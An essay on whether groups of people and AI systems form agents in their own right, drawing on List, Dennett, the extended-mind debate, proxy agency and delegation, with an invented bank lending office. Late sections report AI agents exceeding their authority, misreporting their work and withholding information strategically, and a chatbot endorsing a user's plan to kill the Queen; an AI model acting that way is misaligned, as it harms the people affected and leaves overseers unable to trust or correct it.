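# When a Group of Humans and AI Systems Counts as a New Agent

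## What an agent is, and four ways AI can enter a group's work

A group agent is a group that is itself an agent, with beliefs and goals that explain what it does. Philosophers and social scientists usually give firms, courts, churches and states as examples. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, notes that scholars often trace the idea to a rule of the Roman jurist Ulpian and to the thirteenth-century notion of the corporate body as a *persona ficta*, an invented person.

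For most of that history, the working parts of such groups were people. Many groups now also include AI systems, which read files, draft recommendations and, in some workplaces, make decisions. A group whose working parts include both people and AI systems is a mixed group. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis that draws on network science, treats all-human and all-AI groups as the two ends of a range, with mixed groups in between.

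Theorists disagree about when a group of people and AI systems becomes an agent in its own right. Some hold that the AI merely extends the mind of the person who uses it, and others that only the members ever act. Those who believe in group agents look for different signs of one: procedures that give the group its own view, an ability to answer for its acts, predictable behaviour, information that its parts carry only jointly, or reproduction as a unit. Comparing these positions requires a definition of an agent that does not already favour one of them.

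### Agents and the intentional stance

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are (its beliefs). It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals). And it can interact with its surroundings on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs. In List's example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there to get it. Both states are needed to explain the action, because the person would not go if they thought there was no tea or did not want any.

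These conditions don't require consciousness or a brain, and they set a fairly low bar. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) break agency into seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has these capacities only to a modest degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent. They add that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency.

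Beliefs and goals are hard to observe directly, even in people. Philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) approaches them through three strategies for predicting behavior. In the physical stance, we work out what a thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume the thing will work as designed, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we explain and predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This stance helps most when we can't predict from the design either. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. A chess player does this when reasoning that the computer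 will leave a knight alone because taking it would later lead to losing a rook.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance does not turn everything into an agent. One could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone knew that already, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power and the lectern does not qualify. Anyone can take the stance towards anything, but whether it works is an objective matter. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that the stance predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

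Dennett holds that reliable success of this kind is all there is to having beliefs and goals. List treats it only as good evidence, and holds that something is an agent because it actually meets the three conditions. The disagreement makes little difference for a person or a cat, but it could matter a good deal for an office, where it is much less clear which states would count as beliefs and goals, or where they would be.

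### Joint action, group agents and answerable agents

Joint action is several agents doing something together, whether or not they form a group agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the examples of people walking together, several individuals painting a house, and a football team executing a pass play. List mentions workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Strikers may share an intention and may achieve something none of them could alone, but the agents are still the individual workers.

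Philip Pettit, who developed much of this theory with List, uses a beach rescue in *Five elements of group agency* (2023) to show what a group needs beyond acting together to count as an agent. A child is drowning, nobody can save it alone, and the bystanders form a human chain into the water. They have acted together, but they had a plan only for that afternoon and no standing way of making plans. Suppose there had been a life raft on the beach, or the same people had been out hiking and the child was on a crumbling cliff edge. We could not work out from how the group was organised what it would have done, and could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with.

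A court is a better candidate. It keeps receiving new cases, and it has settled rules for who hears them and how the judges vote. The court also continues when judges retire, so one can ask how it would have ruled on different facts and expect an answer that does not depend entirely on who was sitting that day. A firm likewise has procedures for pursuing its purposes when markets or managers change. List argues that such bodies really are agents, since social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without assuming this. Others reject the argument, so for now we can say only that a court or a firm may be a group agent.

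An agent also need not be capable of bearing responsibility. A fox has beliefs and goals of a sort, but people don't hold it responsible for what it does. For responsibility, List also requires a capacity to judge right and wrong, access to the relevant information, and control over the choice. Legal standing is a separate matter, as Fourie stresses. The law lets a corporation own property, enter contracts and sue in its own name. A dormant shell company has this standing even though it does nothing. A bank's local office usually has no legal personality of its own, but it might still act as a unit.

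### Augmentation, delegation, substitution and emergence

People use the words for AI's role at work loosely. It helps to fix them by asking who decides.

In augmentation, AI contributes to a person's work, but the person still makes the decisions. Raisch and Krakowski's *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021) uses the term more broadly, for close collaboration between humans and machines on a task, and contrasts it with automation, where machines take over the task. How much of the work a machine does doesn't reliably show who is in charge. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI in everyday life and work, separates execution, involvement and decision authority. Participants often described workflows in which AI would do large parts of a job and a person would keep authority at the points that mattered. So if an AI system does what would have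 been two days of preparation and a person then takes two minutes to decide, that still counts as augmentation.

In delegation, a person or body, called the principal, gives an AI system a task and some authority to act on their behalf. The principal keeps control of the goal and can take the authority back. (Economists use "agent" more narrowly, to mean the delegate in the principal-agent problem, where the delegate's motives differ from the principal's.) *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right to let software act through one's own online accounts, with similar limits: the user can revoke permission and remains the contracting party, and the software may do only what the user was already entitled to do and has authorised.

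Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation in this sense involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a job, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. The delegate usually also has some discretion over how to carry out the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that current AI agents have more of it because they work from vague instructions in ordinary language.

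One experiment separates augmentation from delegation unusually well because it used the same AI throughout. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player privately valued differently. In one game a language model acted as an Advisor and proposed moves that the player could accept or ignore. In another it was a Coach and commented on the player's own proposals. In the third it was a Delegate and made the move itself, though players chose at every turn whether to use it. Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when the Delegate was available. The AI's proposals created more joint value than the players' own in every condition, but players with an Advisor or a Coach changed, overrode or ignored them.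 The games are stylised and the numbers may not carry over to other settings, but the experiment shows that changing who decides can change what a group achieves even when none of its members, human or AI, has become more capable.

In substitution, an AI system takes over a role that a person used to hold, including its decisions. According to Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021) in *Humans and Technology*, this is possible because some newer technologies, unlike earlier ones, can develop the procedure an organisation follows or select the action within it. The organisation can still replace the system or abolish the role, as it could have dismissed the person, but there is no longer a person in the role who handed over a task and can take it back.

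In practice, these categories blur into one another. If everyone who knew how to do a delegated task has left, the group still has the formal power to take it back but can hardly use that power, so the arrangement has drifted towards substitution. Augmentation drifts the same way when a person approves every AI recommendation without reading it.

A group agent emerges when a group comes to act on beliefs and goals that cannot be identified by examining any single member. Augmentation, delegation and substitution describe the relationship between one person and one AI system, whereas emergence describes the whole group. Emergence is therefore not the final stage of a progression that begins with augmentation. It could accompany any of the other three or occur without them, since an all-human firm might also be a group agent. A group in which AI makes most of the decisions may or may not have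 goals of its own.

A group may have more members than it seems to, because what looks like one AI system may be a small organisation of AI agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that several agents may have planned, debated, revised and checked a piece of work before any person sees it.

### A lending office in four arrangements

In the following invented example, only the AI's role changes. A bank's local office lends to small businesses. Six loan officers work there under a manager, who answers to the bank's head office. For each application, someone has to gather the accounts, judge the risk, approve or refuse the loan, and set the terms.

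Arrangement A is augmentation. An AI system reads each application and its bank statements and writes a summary, and the officers read the summaries and decide.

In arrangement B, the officers are principals who delegate decisions on small loans, say those under $20,000, to an AI system. The system approves or refuses these loans without asking the officers. They still handle all larger loans, and they can lower the limit or stop delegating altogether.

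Arrangement C is substitution, in which AI systems hold the six officers' posts. For loans of every size, they judge the risk, make the decision and set the terms. The manager and head office are still people, so the group remains mixed.

In arrangement D, the office as a whole steadily pursues a pattern of lending over many months, with about two thirds of its money going to short loans for shops that have borrowed before. When a large new customer pushes that share down, later decisions bring it back up. The pattern also returns after an officer leaves and after an update to the AI. No officer or AI system in the office aims at this pattern, and the manager never asked for it. Each member aims at something more local. The summaries put repayment history at the top, busy officers favour files they can finish quickly, and the manager's monthly review concentrates on late payments. D does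 not specify who holds which post, so the office could show this pattern while staffed as in A, B or C. Theories of group agency differ on whether the office literally "pursues" it.

One practical reason for the bank to care is that the answer helps it predict what replacing officers or AI systems would change. If the pattern comes from the goals of particular officers or AI systems, replacing them should change it. If the office has a goal of its own, the bank could replace every one of them in turn and still see the same pattern of loans a year later.

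Oversight also depends on the answer. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one human expert can reliably supervise. They also warn that small misunderstandings can spread through long chains of delegation when each link carries out any instruction that breaks no firm rule. Supervising each link more closely would help with that, but it might not help in arrangement D, where an inspector could examine every officer and AI system and find nothing wrong with any of them. Chai and Railton note that interactions between agents can produce effects that are absent when the agents are tested in isolation.

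Whether the office is an agent also affects who can be blamed. Suppose sound new businesses in the town cannot get loans, though no member of the office decided to shut them out. If the office is an agent, it is another candidate for blame, though it might still lack the capacities that responsibility requires. If it is not, the only candidates are the members and whoever designed the way they work together, and none of them may have done much wrong.

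## The view that AI extends a person's own mind

On the simplest account of a person working with an AI system, the only agent is still the person, who can now do more. When a loan officer reads an AI summary of a bakery's accounts and refuses the loan, the refusal is hers, as it would be if she had worked from her own notes. Some philosophers hold that the AI can literally become part of her mind. If they are right, a mixed group is a group of people whose minds are extended by AI, and the question of whether it is a group agent is the same as for an all-human court or firm.

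### Otto's notebook

The main argument for this view comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the argument into two parts, one about thinking processes and a more contentious one about beliefs.

The argument about processes uses the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in imagination takes about a second. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about a third of that, and players often press it just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would call the implant's work part of her thinking, and they see no relevant difference between the implant and the button. The implant's location inside the skull can't settle the question, because the dispute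 is about whether the mind stops at the skull. So if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity argument.

To apply their view to beliefs, Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

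Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They answer that this adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, and that we could complicate Inga's case just as pointlessly by adding her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto with an identical brain, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. Since nothing inside their heads differs, the difference in what they believe must lie in the notebooks.

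A notebook counts as part of Otto's mind only if he uses it in a certain way. It is constantly available to him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. Clark and Chalmers consider these features crucial. Otto also consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there, but they are unsure whether this is necessary, because people may be able to pick up beliefs they never consciously endorsed, for example through subliminal perception. Where the conditions hold, they regard Otto himself as a system made up of his body and his notebook, so the notebook doesn't create a second agent.

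Other people can also serve the same role as the notebook. Clark and Chalmers mention a spouse who remembers names for her husband, and suggest that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. So being an agent does not by itself prevent an AI system from extending someone's mind.

### An AI assistant put through the conditions

Suppose the loan officer consults an AI assistant all day about customers, rules and risks.

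The assistant seems to meet the condition of constant availability, since it is on the officer's computer and phone. Occasional outages would not matter much, as Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep either. But Otto's notebook also gives him the same address, 53rd Street, every time he looks. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the officer might ask about the same bakery twice and get two different assessments. The company that owns the model can also change it. Clark and Chalmers do not think the possibility of tampering disqualifies a notebook, because a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but with AI, changes from outside are routine. If the assistant's answers were among the officer's beliefs, a software update could change what she believes about a customer while she slept.

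The assistant mostly meets the easy-access condition. Typing a question is slower than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers accept slow connections as long as the person can get the information without difficulty.

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition to meet. Otto does not check his notebook, but the officer often should check the assistant, because language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a language model fails this condition when people use it well, and describe it as "consulted, not extended". That may be too strict, since people double-check their own mental arithmetic and we still count it as part of their thinking. Clark and Chalmers also allow trust to be limited to one domain, as with a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. The officer might reasonably trust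 the assistant to find a customer's last three bank statements but not to judge whether the customer will repay.

The case for calling her notes part of her mind is strong, because an assistant that stores them and gives them back is close to Otto's notebook and satisfies even the condition of past endorsement. The case is much weaker for a new conclusion that the assistant generates, since she has never endorsed it and might have got a different one an hour earlier.

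### Clark on generative AI, and AI extenders

Clark remains optimistic. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark predicts that people will get used to extending their minds with personalised AI, and says that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in the brain. He also sees a need for care and, according to *Doom Researching* (2026), has written of "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking.

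Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built a chatbot called Digital Andy from an OpenAI model and a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, a separate program searches the store for the most relevant passages, adds them to the question and sends both to the model. The model therefore relies on an outside record to answer, much as Otto relies on his notebook. When asked who Otto was, the model discussed the Germanic origins of the name without the store, but correctly described the man with the notebook when it had the store.

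Even so, Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy probably doesn't qualify, because Otto decides to open his notebook, while the model receives passages automatically. They call this the agency problem, though the three say in a footnote that they disagree about how much it matters. Newer models that initiate their own searches avoid this problem.

The agency problem applies to people too. Clark's general position is that thinking can spread beyond a living body but remains centred on it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view and then challenges it. An officer who asks the assistant to compare two bakeries is at the centre of that process. If the system has already screened the morning's applications and shows her only the ones it rates as promising, she is not obviously at the centre. But the two cases aren't sharply distinct, since her own memories also come to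 mind unasked. Smart and colleagues allow that a helper who watched Otto and fetched facts as he needed them might still belong to his extended mind.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, define an extender, with AI in mind, as something outside a person that is closely coupled to them, enables or improves their thinking, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. Sometimes the person's own skill has also withered by then. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a system E, and distinguish this from A + E, where the two work together as a collective, and from A ← E, where the system replaces the person. In the terms used here, A[E] is a close form of augmentation and A ← E is substitution.

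Their example is translation. Someone who has a machine translate a whole novel has outsourced the job, while someone who works through the text with the machine, leaves it the easy passages and learns where it tends to fail has an extender, and may translate better than either could alone. Automatic endorsement is not a problem for this account, because a good user is expected to correct the machine. But this weakens the parallel with memory that made Otto's case persuasive, since checking a translation line by line is a lot like checking a colleague's work.

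Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that the system's lack of autonomy is crucial, since otherwise the arrangement is a collaboration. Chalmers similarly argued at a 2024 conference that social AI systems will extend the mind less as they become more like agents, according to Robophilosophy's report *Keynote by David Chalmers*. If so, the view fits fewer AI systems now than it did in 2019, when most of them acted only in response to a request.

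### The coupling objection and cognitive bloat

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. A diver's thinking depends from moment to moment on her air tank, and her actions affect how fast it empties, but nobody concludes that the tank is part of her mind. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on a page means something only because people agree on how to read it.

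The best reply is that Clark and Chalmers rely on what the notebook does for Otto, and coupling matters only because it lets the notebook keep serving that function. If the address in the notebook changed, Otto would walk to a different street, just as Inga would if her memory changed. An air tank does not guide a diver in this way. Borrowed meaning does not rule out thinking either, since a person who pictures a written sum in her head is using conventional symbols and is certainly thinking.

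This deals with the air tank example but does not settle the matter. Reading a newspaper can also lead someone to a different street, yet the newspaper is not part of the reader's mind. Supporters of a rival position, embedded cognition, agree that people think with the help of their surroundings. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they deny only that any of those surroundings are literally part of the mind. It is hard to see what observation would decide between the two positions.

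For some purposes we don't need to decide whether an AI system is part of a person's mind or only scaffolding for it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that a company that disrupts the system someone is reasoning with owes them a justification in either case. The number of agents doesn't depend on the answer either, since an officer using a tool is one agent whether or not her mind includes it. The objection challenges the claim about where her mind ends, but it gives no reason to think that she and the tool form a second agent.

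The other well-known objection, cognitive bloat, is that if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then so are every useful tool, the library and the whole internet. Clark and Chalmers answered in 1998 that the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, unless the person using it was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Cases between Otto's notebook and the internet would meet the conditions less and less, and some would have no definite answer.

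That was a good answer in 1998, but it is less convincing for an AI assistant on a phone. Many users now rely on their assistant, are practised at using it and trust it. If constant availability, easy access and automatic endorsement are enough for belief, such a user already believes whatever the assistant would say about the melting point of tungsten, even if she has never thought about tungsten. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this conclusion. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about that condition, but it seems worth keeping for AI, even though it means that a newly generated answer is not among a person's beliefs until she accepts it. The assistant might still take part in her thinking before then, as the button that rotates shapes does in Tetris.

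Others deal with bloat by treating the mind's extension as a matter of degree. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, holds that thinking can be more or less spread across a person and their surroundings, depending on factors like how long the connection lasts, how much the person trusts the source and how closely it is tailored to them. Otto's notebook scores high, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores low. This view describes real cases well but helps less with counting agents, because it sets no point at which a tool stops being part of the person.

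### Does a pair make a third entity?

Clark and Chalmers describe a person coupled to a tool as "a cognitive system in its own right". One could use that phrase to make a different claim, that the pair is something new and distinct from the person.

Levin (2026), in *Vibe-Creation*, argues that when a person works with generative AI, a "Third Entity" emerges, an agent that exists only while the work lasts. Levin starts from the claim that the two think in fundamentally different ways, the person with symbols, intentions and unspoken know-how, and the model by moving through a geometric space of meanings. When they work together, each response changes what the person wants, which changes her next prompt and so the next response. The result is something that neither could have specified beforehand.

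The process described will be familiar to anyone who has drafted something with a chatbot, but mutual influence and an unpredictable result don't show that a new agent exists. A carpenter making a table might find an interesting knot in the plank and change the design, which exposes more of the grain and leads to another change. The carpenter and the plank have influenced each other, and nobody could have specified the table in advance, but no third agent made it. Two friends who plan a holiday together also change each other's wishes, and we would normally call that joint action.

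To show that the person and the AI form a further agent, Levin would need to find beliefs and goals that belong to the pair and explain what the pair does. The paper instead attributes the purpose to the person. Levin says that the AI has no stake in the outcome, while the person starts the work, judges the result and remains responsible for it. Levin calls this "asymmetric emergence". But if all the goals are the person's, we can explain everything the pair does by saying that she pursued them with the AI's help and changed her mind along the way.

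Levin also contrasts the Third Entity with the extended mind, which the paper describes as treating technology as a passive prosthesis. That description isn't quite fair to Clark and Chalmers, who call their position *active* externalism. One of their examples is a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles to help think of words.

Better evidence for a third entity would be a pattern like the one in arrangement D, which neither the officer nor her assistant alone aimed at and which returned after the bank replaced either of them. Such a pattern would be hard to explain as the work of one person with extended abilities. Levin gives no case of this kind, and an entity that dissolves when the work is done could hardly last long enough to show one.

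Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) make a related proposal that is easier to defend. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, they coin the word "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person steers from within and what outside tools extend. This captures the true part of Levin's description, that AI can help form an intention as well as carry it out, and we can accept it without adding an agent. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make a different claim, that there is an additional mind. They think it plausible that the character a chatbot plays is a real thing with beliefs and desires, and that it emerges as the user and the model each form a picture of the other's mind. Even if they are right, the character is someone the user talks to, so the conversation would have gained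 a participant, but it would not follow that the pair had become an agent.

### Where augmentation stops

If the officer plus AI is still just the officer, her reasons should determine the decision on the loan. Suppose she refuses the bakery a loan because its sales are falling, and would have approved it if they had held steady. Then she made the decision, however much of the analysis the AI did. Suppose instead that she can say only that the system rated the bakery as high risk. She never had the reasons behind the rating and may have no way to find them out. Otto, too, can say little more about the museum than that its address is in his notebook, but he wrote it there himself after hearing or reading something he took to be true.

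An AI stops augmenting a person's mind when it supplies conclusions whose grounds she has never considered and could not now assess, though she may still sign off on them. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies will have a motive to keep people in this position, since an "extended" human can do a job that the law forbids an autonomous system from doing alone, and can take the blame when something goes wrong.

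The more automatically the officer endorses what the assistant tells her, the better the assistant meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and the less likely she is to catch its mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. They also discuss a study of experienced doctors who had begun to use AI in bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share in which these doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. We would expect this if losing an extender can leave people worse off than they were before they had it. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Older research on calculators found that students' skills improved, and whether generative AI is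 different is still an open question.

A second person often catches the first one's mistakes. Osler gives the example of a long-married couple who correct each other as they remember an event together. A chatbot can feel like a second person without correcting the user's mistakes. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It told him that he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler argues that in such cases a delusion can spread across the person and the AI, with the chatbot serving as both a tool for thinking and a companion that seems to confirm the person's thoughts.

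In the bank's lending office, arrangement A is augmentation as long as the officers can give their own reasons and would check the accounts when a summary looked wrong. Arrangement B goes beyond augmentation for the small loans that the officers delegate. Arrangement D is harder to explain as augmentation because, even if every officer's mind includes an AI system, none of those extended minds has the aim of maintaining the office's pattern of lending. Anyone who thinks the office contains only people and their extensions has to explain the pattern as a by-product of the officers' separate decisions.

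## The view that only the members act

If the lending office contains only people and the tools they use, then strictly speaking only the officers lend money, not the office itself. "The bank refused the loan" is shorthand for something one or more people did in the bank's name. Philosophers call this position individualism about groups. Individualists accept that people in organisations do things they would never do alone, but they deny that the organisation is a further agent with its own beliefs and goals.

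An individualist has to explain how several people can do one thing together. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends an answer based on grammar against three proposed counterexamples. "The villagers built a bridge" can mean that each villager individually built a bridge, in which case there may be as many bridges as villagers. Or it can mean that there was one bridge-building, and that every villager, and nobody else, was an agent of it. The second reading describes joint action, yet the only agents it mentions are villagers. This removes one reason to believe in group agents, which is that we seem to talk about them all the time, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

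### How one person's act becomes the bank's

Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) takes up the harder problem of how one person's act, such as signing a letter, can count as the act of a whole bank. A proxy is someone whose act, in the right conditions, counts as the act of another person or group. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers.

The rules of chess define what a king can do, but a particular piece of wood is the king only because both players treat it as the king. Being the king is what Ludwig calls a status function, which a thing can serve only because the people involved accept that it does. Banknotes and royal seals have status functions too. A status role is a status function held by an agent, such as a judge or an employee, who has to accept the role and act to fulfil it.

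A spokesperson has a status role. In the simplest case, the members of a group all agree on a message and choose someone to deliver it. The audience must also know about the arrangement, or they would take the message as her own opinion. When she reads it out, the group commits itself to the message, because both sides have accepted that her words will do this. She therefore takes only the last step in making the announcement, and the members who authorised her are agents of it too.

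Most proxies have more freedom than this. If I give a broker power of attorney over my savings, I buy and sell shares through the broker. But I don't intentionally buy the particular shares the broker picks, and I may never hear of them. Similarly, if a club asks its president to hire staff and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired him, even if no other member had him in mind. Proxies can also appoint further proxies, as a manager does when she hires a loan officer, so thousands of people can act as one bank, although a person takes every step.

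Ludwig argues that people who join an organisation accept its structure and the powers of its various roles, much as one can accept a contract without reading the fine print. On this view, even bank employees who joined long after the founders set up these arrangements have authorised others to act for the bank. The argument is weaker for people who join under duress or only pretend to go along. But even if some members contributed nothing to an act, that would show only that a group can act without all of its members taking part, not that it has a mind of its own.

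The view therefore provides a test for anything that a group supposedly did. We find whoever did it and ask who authorised them to do it in the group's name. We then ask the same about whoever gave that authority, until we reach people who simply accepted the arrangement. If the chain is complete, we have explained the act without a group agent.

### Groups as synchronised individuals

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution, using the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. When people run to the same shelter in a storm, each wants to get dry and they have no common aim. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together also seem to have no common aim, since each tries to grab the catch for itself. Early humans who hunted antelope did form a common aim, and each knew the other's part as well as their own. Much later, when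 groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else, people came to coordinate through shared conventions. Spiegel describes all of this as individuals synchronising their intentions, and holds that they must all share at least the intention to belong to the group.

Spiegel then answers three arguments that List and Pettit give for group agents. One is that we often explain events more simply by treating a group as a single agent. Spiegel accepts this but says that a convenient explanation doesn't show that the things it refers to exist. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than the laws of statistical mechanics, which describe the particles in a gas, but physicists can derive thermodynamics from statistical mechanics. The comparison doesn't clearly help the individualist, though. Physicists who explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules don't conclude that the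 gas has no temperature. Even if we could explain everything a bank does through its members, we might still conclude that the bank is an agent made of people.

List and Pettit also point out that members with consistent opinions can produce inconsistent majority votes. They infer that a rational group needs attitudes that don't simply mirror its members'. Spiegel replies that we could equally say these people have failed to form a group on that question, or we could adjust the voting rules until most of them accept the result.

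The third argument concerns blame. American regulators fined Facebook about $5 billion after Cambridge Analytica collected the data of some 87 million users, and such a penalty seems to presuppose that Facebook itself did something wrong. Spiegel objects that fines only reach individuals, and often the wrong ones, such as an employee who knew nothing and loses her job when profits fall. It would be better to name in advance the people accountable for each matter. This is a good argument about how to punish, but it does not settle whether Facebook is an agent, since a fine could be unfair to employees even if it is.

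Spiegel writes about human beings, and it is doubtful whether a lending system can intend to belong to an office. If it can't, it is not among the individuals who synchronise, and a mixed group is a group of people using unusually capable equipment.

### Whether an AI system can be a proxy

AI systems are easier to include in Ludwig's theory. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, develops it into an account of who is to blame when a proxy does harm, and requires a proxy to be an agent that accepts its role. An estate agent clearly meets this requirement. A dog does not, because its owner cannot authorise it to do anything, though the owner may have to pay for what it breaks. AI systems are an intermediate case. Unlike dogs, they can follow instructions about the limits of their authority, but it is unclear whether a system that replies "I will stay within these limits" has accepted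 a role or only produced the sentence.

The individualist may not need to decide whether an AI system can be a bank's proxy. A banknote is money because an official mint printed it to an authorised pattern, and the note didn't have to accept anything. A bank and its customers could similarly agree that a loan approval counts as the bank's if the system produced it under the bank's rules. The system would then not be a proxy, and people at the bank would have used it to lend the money. This account works well for software that applies a fixed formula, but less well for an AI agent that interprets vague instructions, because the agent, unlike a printing press, has choices to make.

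Lawyers face the same question. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the standard American statement of agency law, under which an agency relationship exists only if both sides show that they agree to it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can give legal effect to what AI systems do without making them legal persons, while keeping humans responsible.

We also need to know whose proxy a system would be. Ludwig considers a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's money. The guardian acts in the child's name but is not the child's proxy, because the child never authorised the guardian, even indirectly. Suppose a bank's head office installs a system that sends refusals over a loan officer's signature without asking her. The system acts in her name, but the refusals are the bank's, not hers.

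### What a principal hands over

For the individualist, every case of AI at work is a chain of principals and delegates, and the task is to find out what each gave the next. Tomašev and colleagues include monitoring as well as the task, authority, responsibility and accountability. The power to withdraw also belongs on the list.

In arrangement B, the task is to decide on loans under $20,000. A principal can describe a task like this in detail, or give only the aim and let the delegate break it into parts.

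The authority is harder to pin down. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which sites the agent may use, whether it can hire other agents, or when it should check back. A delegate can always do more with a power than the principal gave it the power for. Nor can anyone authorise a proxy to do what they are not entitled to do themselves. Garcia-Godinez holds that if a proxy goes beyond its authority, the act is not the principal's. The principal may still have to pay for the damage because of their relationship with the proxy, as employers do for careless employees, but this does not make the act the principal's.

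Responsibility here means the duty to do the work properly, and accountability means having to answer for how it turned out. Both are difficult to assign to an AI system. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal anything important that the agent knows or should know, including the agent's own breaches of duty. Kolt points out that we have no settled way to establish what an AI system knows, and that these systems can already withhold information strategically.

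Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or set off by particular events. It works better when the result is easy to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but the office may not find out for years whether a loan was sound. Kolt observes that a principal usually knows less than the delegate about what the delegate can do and, afterwards, about what it did. The usual remedies of incentives, supervision and penalties may work badly on a system that acts too fast to follow and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Tomašev and colleagues add a problem known from aviation, where junior crew may not speak up to a captain far above them in rank or experience. An AI delegate that tends to please whoever instructs it may likewise fail to object to a bad instruction.

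Who can withdraw the task depends on a person's role. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the owner, who keeps an AI agent running and can shut it down, from the principal, who can revoke its mandate, meaning its authority to act on their behalf. The delegator is whoever assigns a particular task. At the bank, these might be a software company, the bank itself and a loan officer. The officers in arrangement B are the AI system's principals, but their own authority comes from the bank. If the bank revokes the mandate, the system stops lending on the bank's behalf, while the software company can shut it down entirely. Ferreira holds the principal responsible for what the system does while the mandate is in force, and the owner responsible if there is no mandate.

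### What goes wrong when people delegate to AI agents

The individualist's test requires people to be able to tell whether a delegate stayed within its authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests that this is often difficult. The researchers collected 163,487 posts by almost 83,000 Reddit users in eight forums about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They sorted 120 posts about failures into categories by hand, then had a language model search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six. The final list has 23 types of failure in seven groups. It leaves out cases in which an agent was not capable of the job, so it covers how agents behave when entrusted with work. Some agents exceeded their authority, some misreported what they had done, and some used up time and money without making progress.

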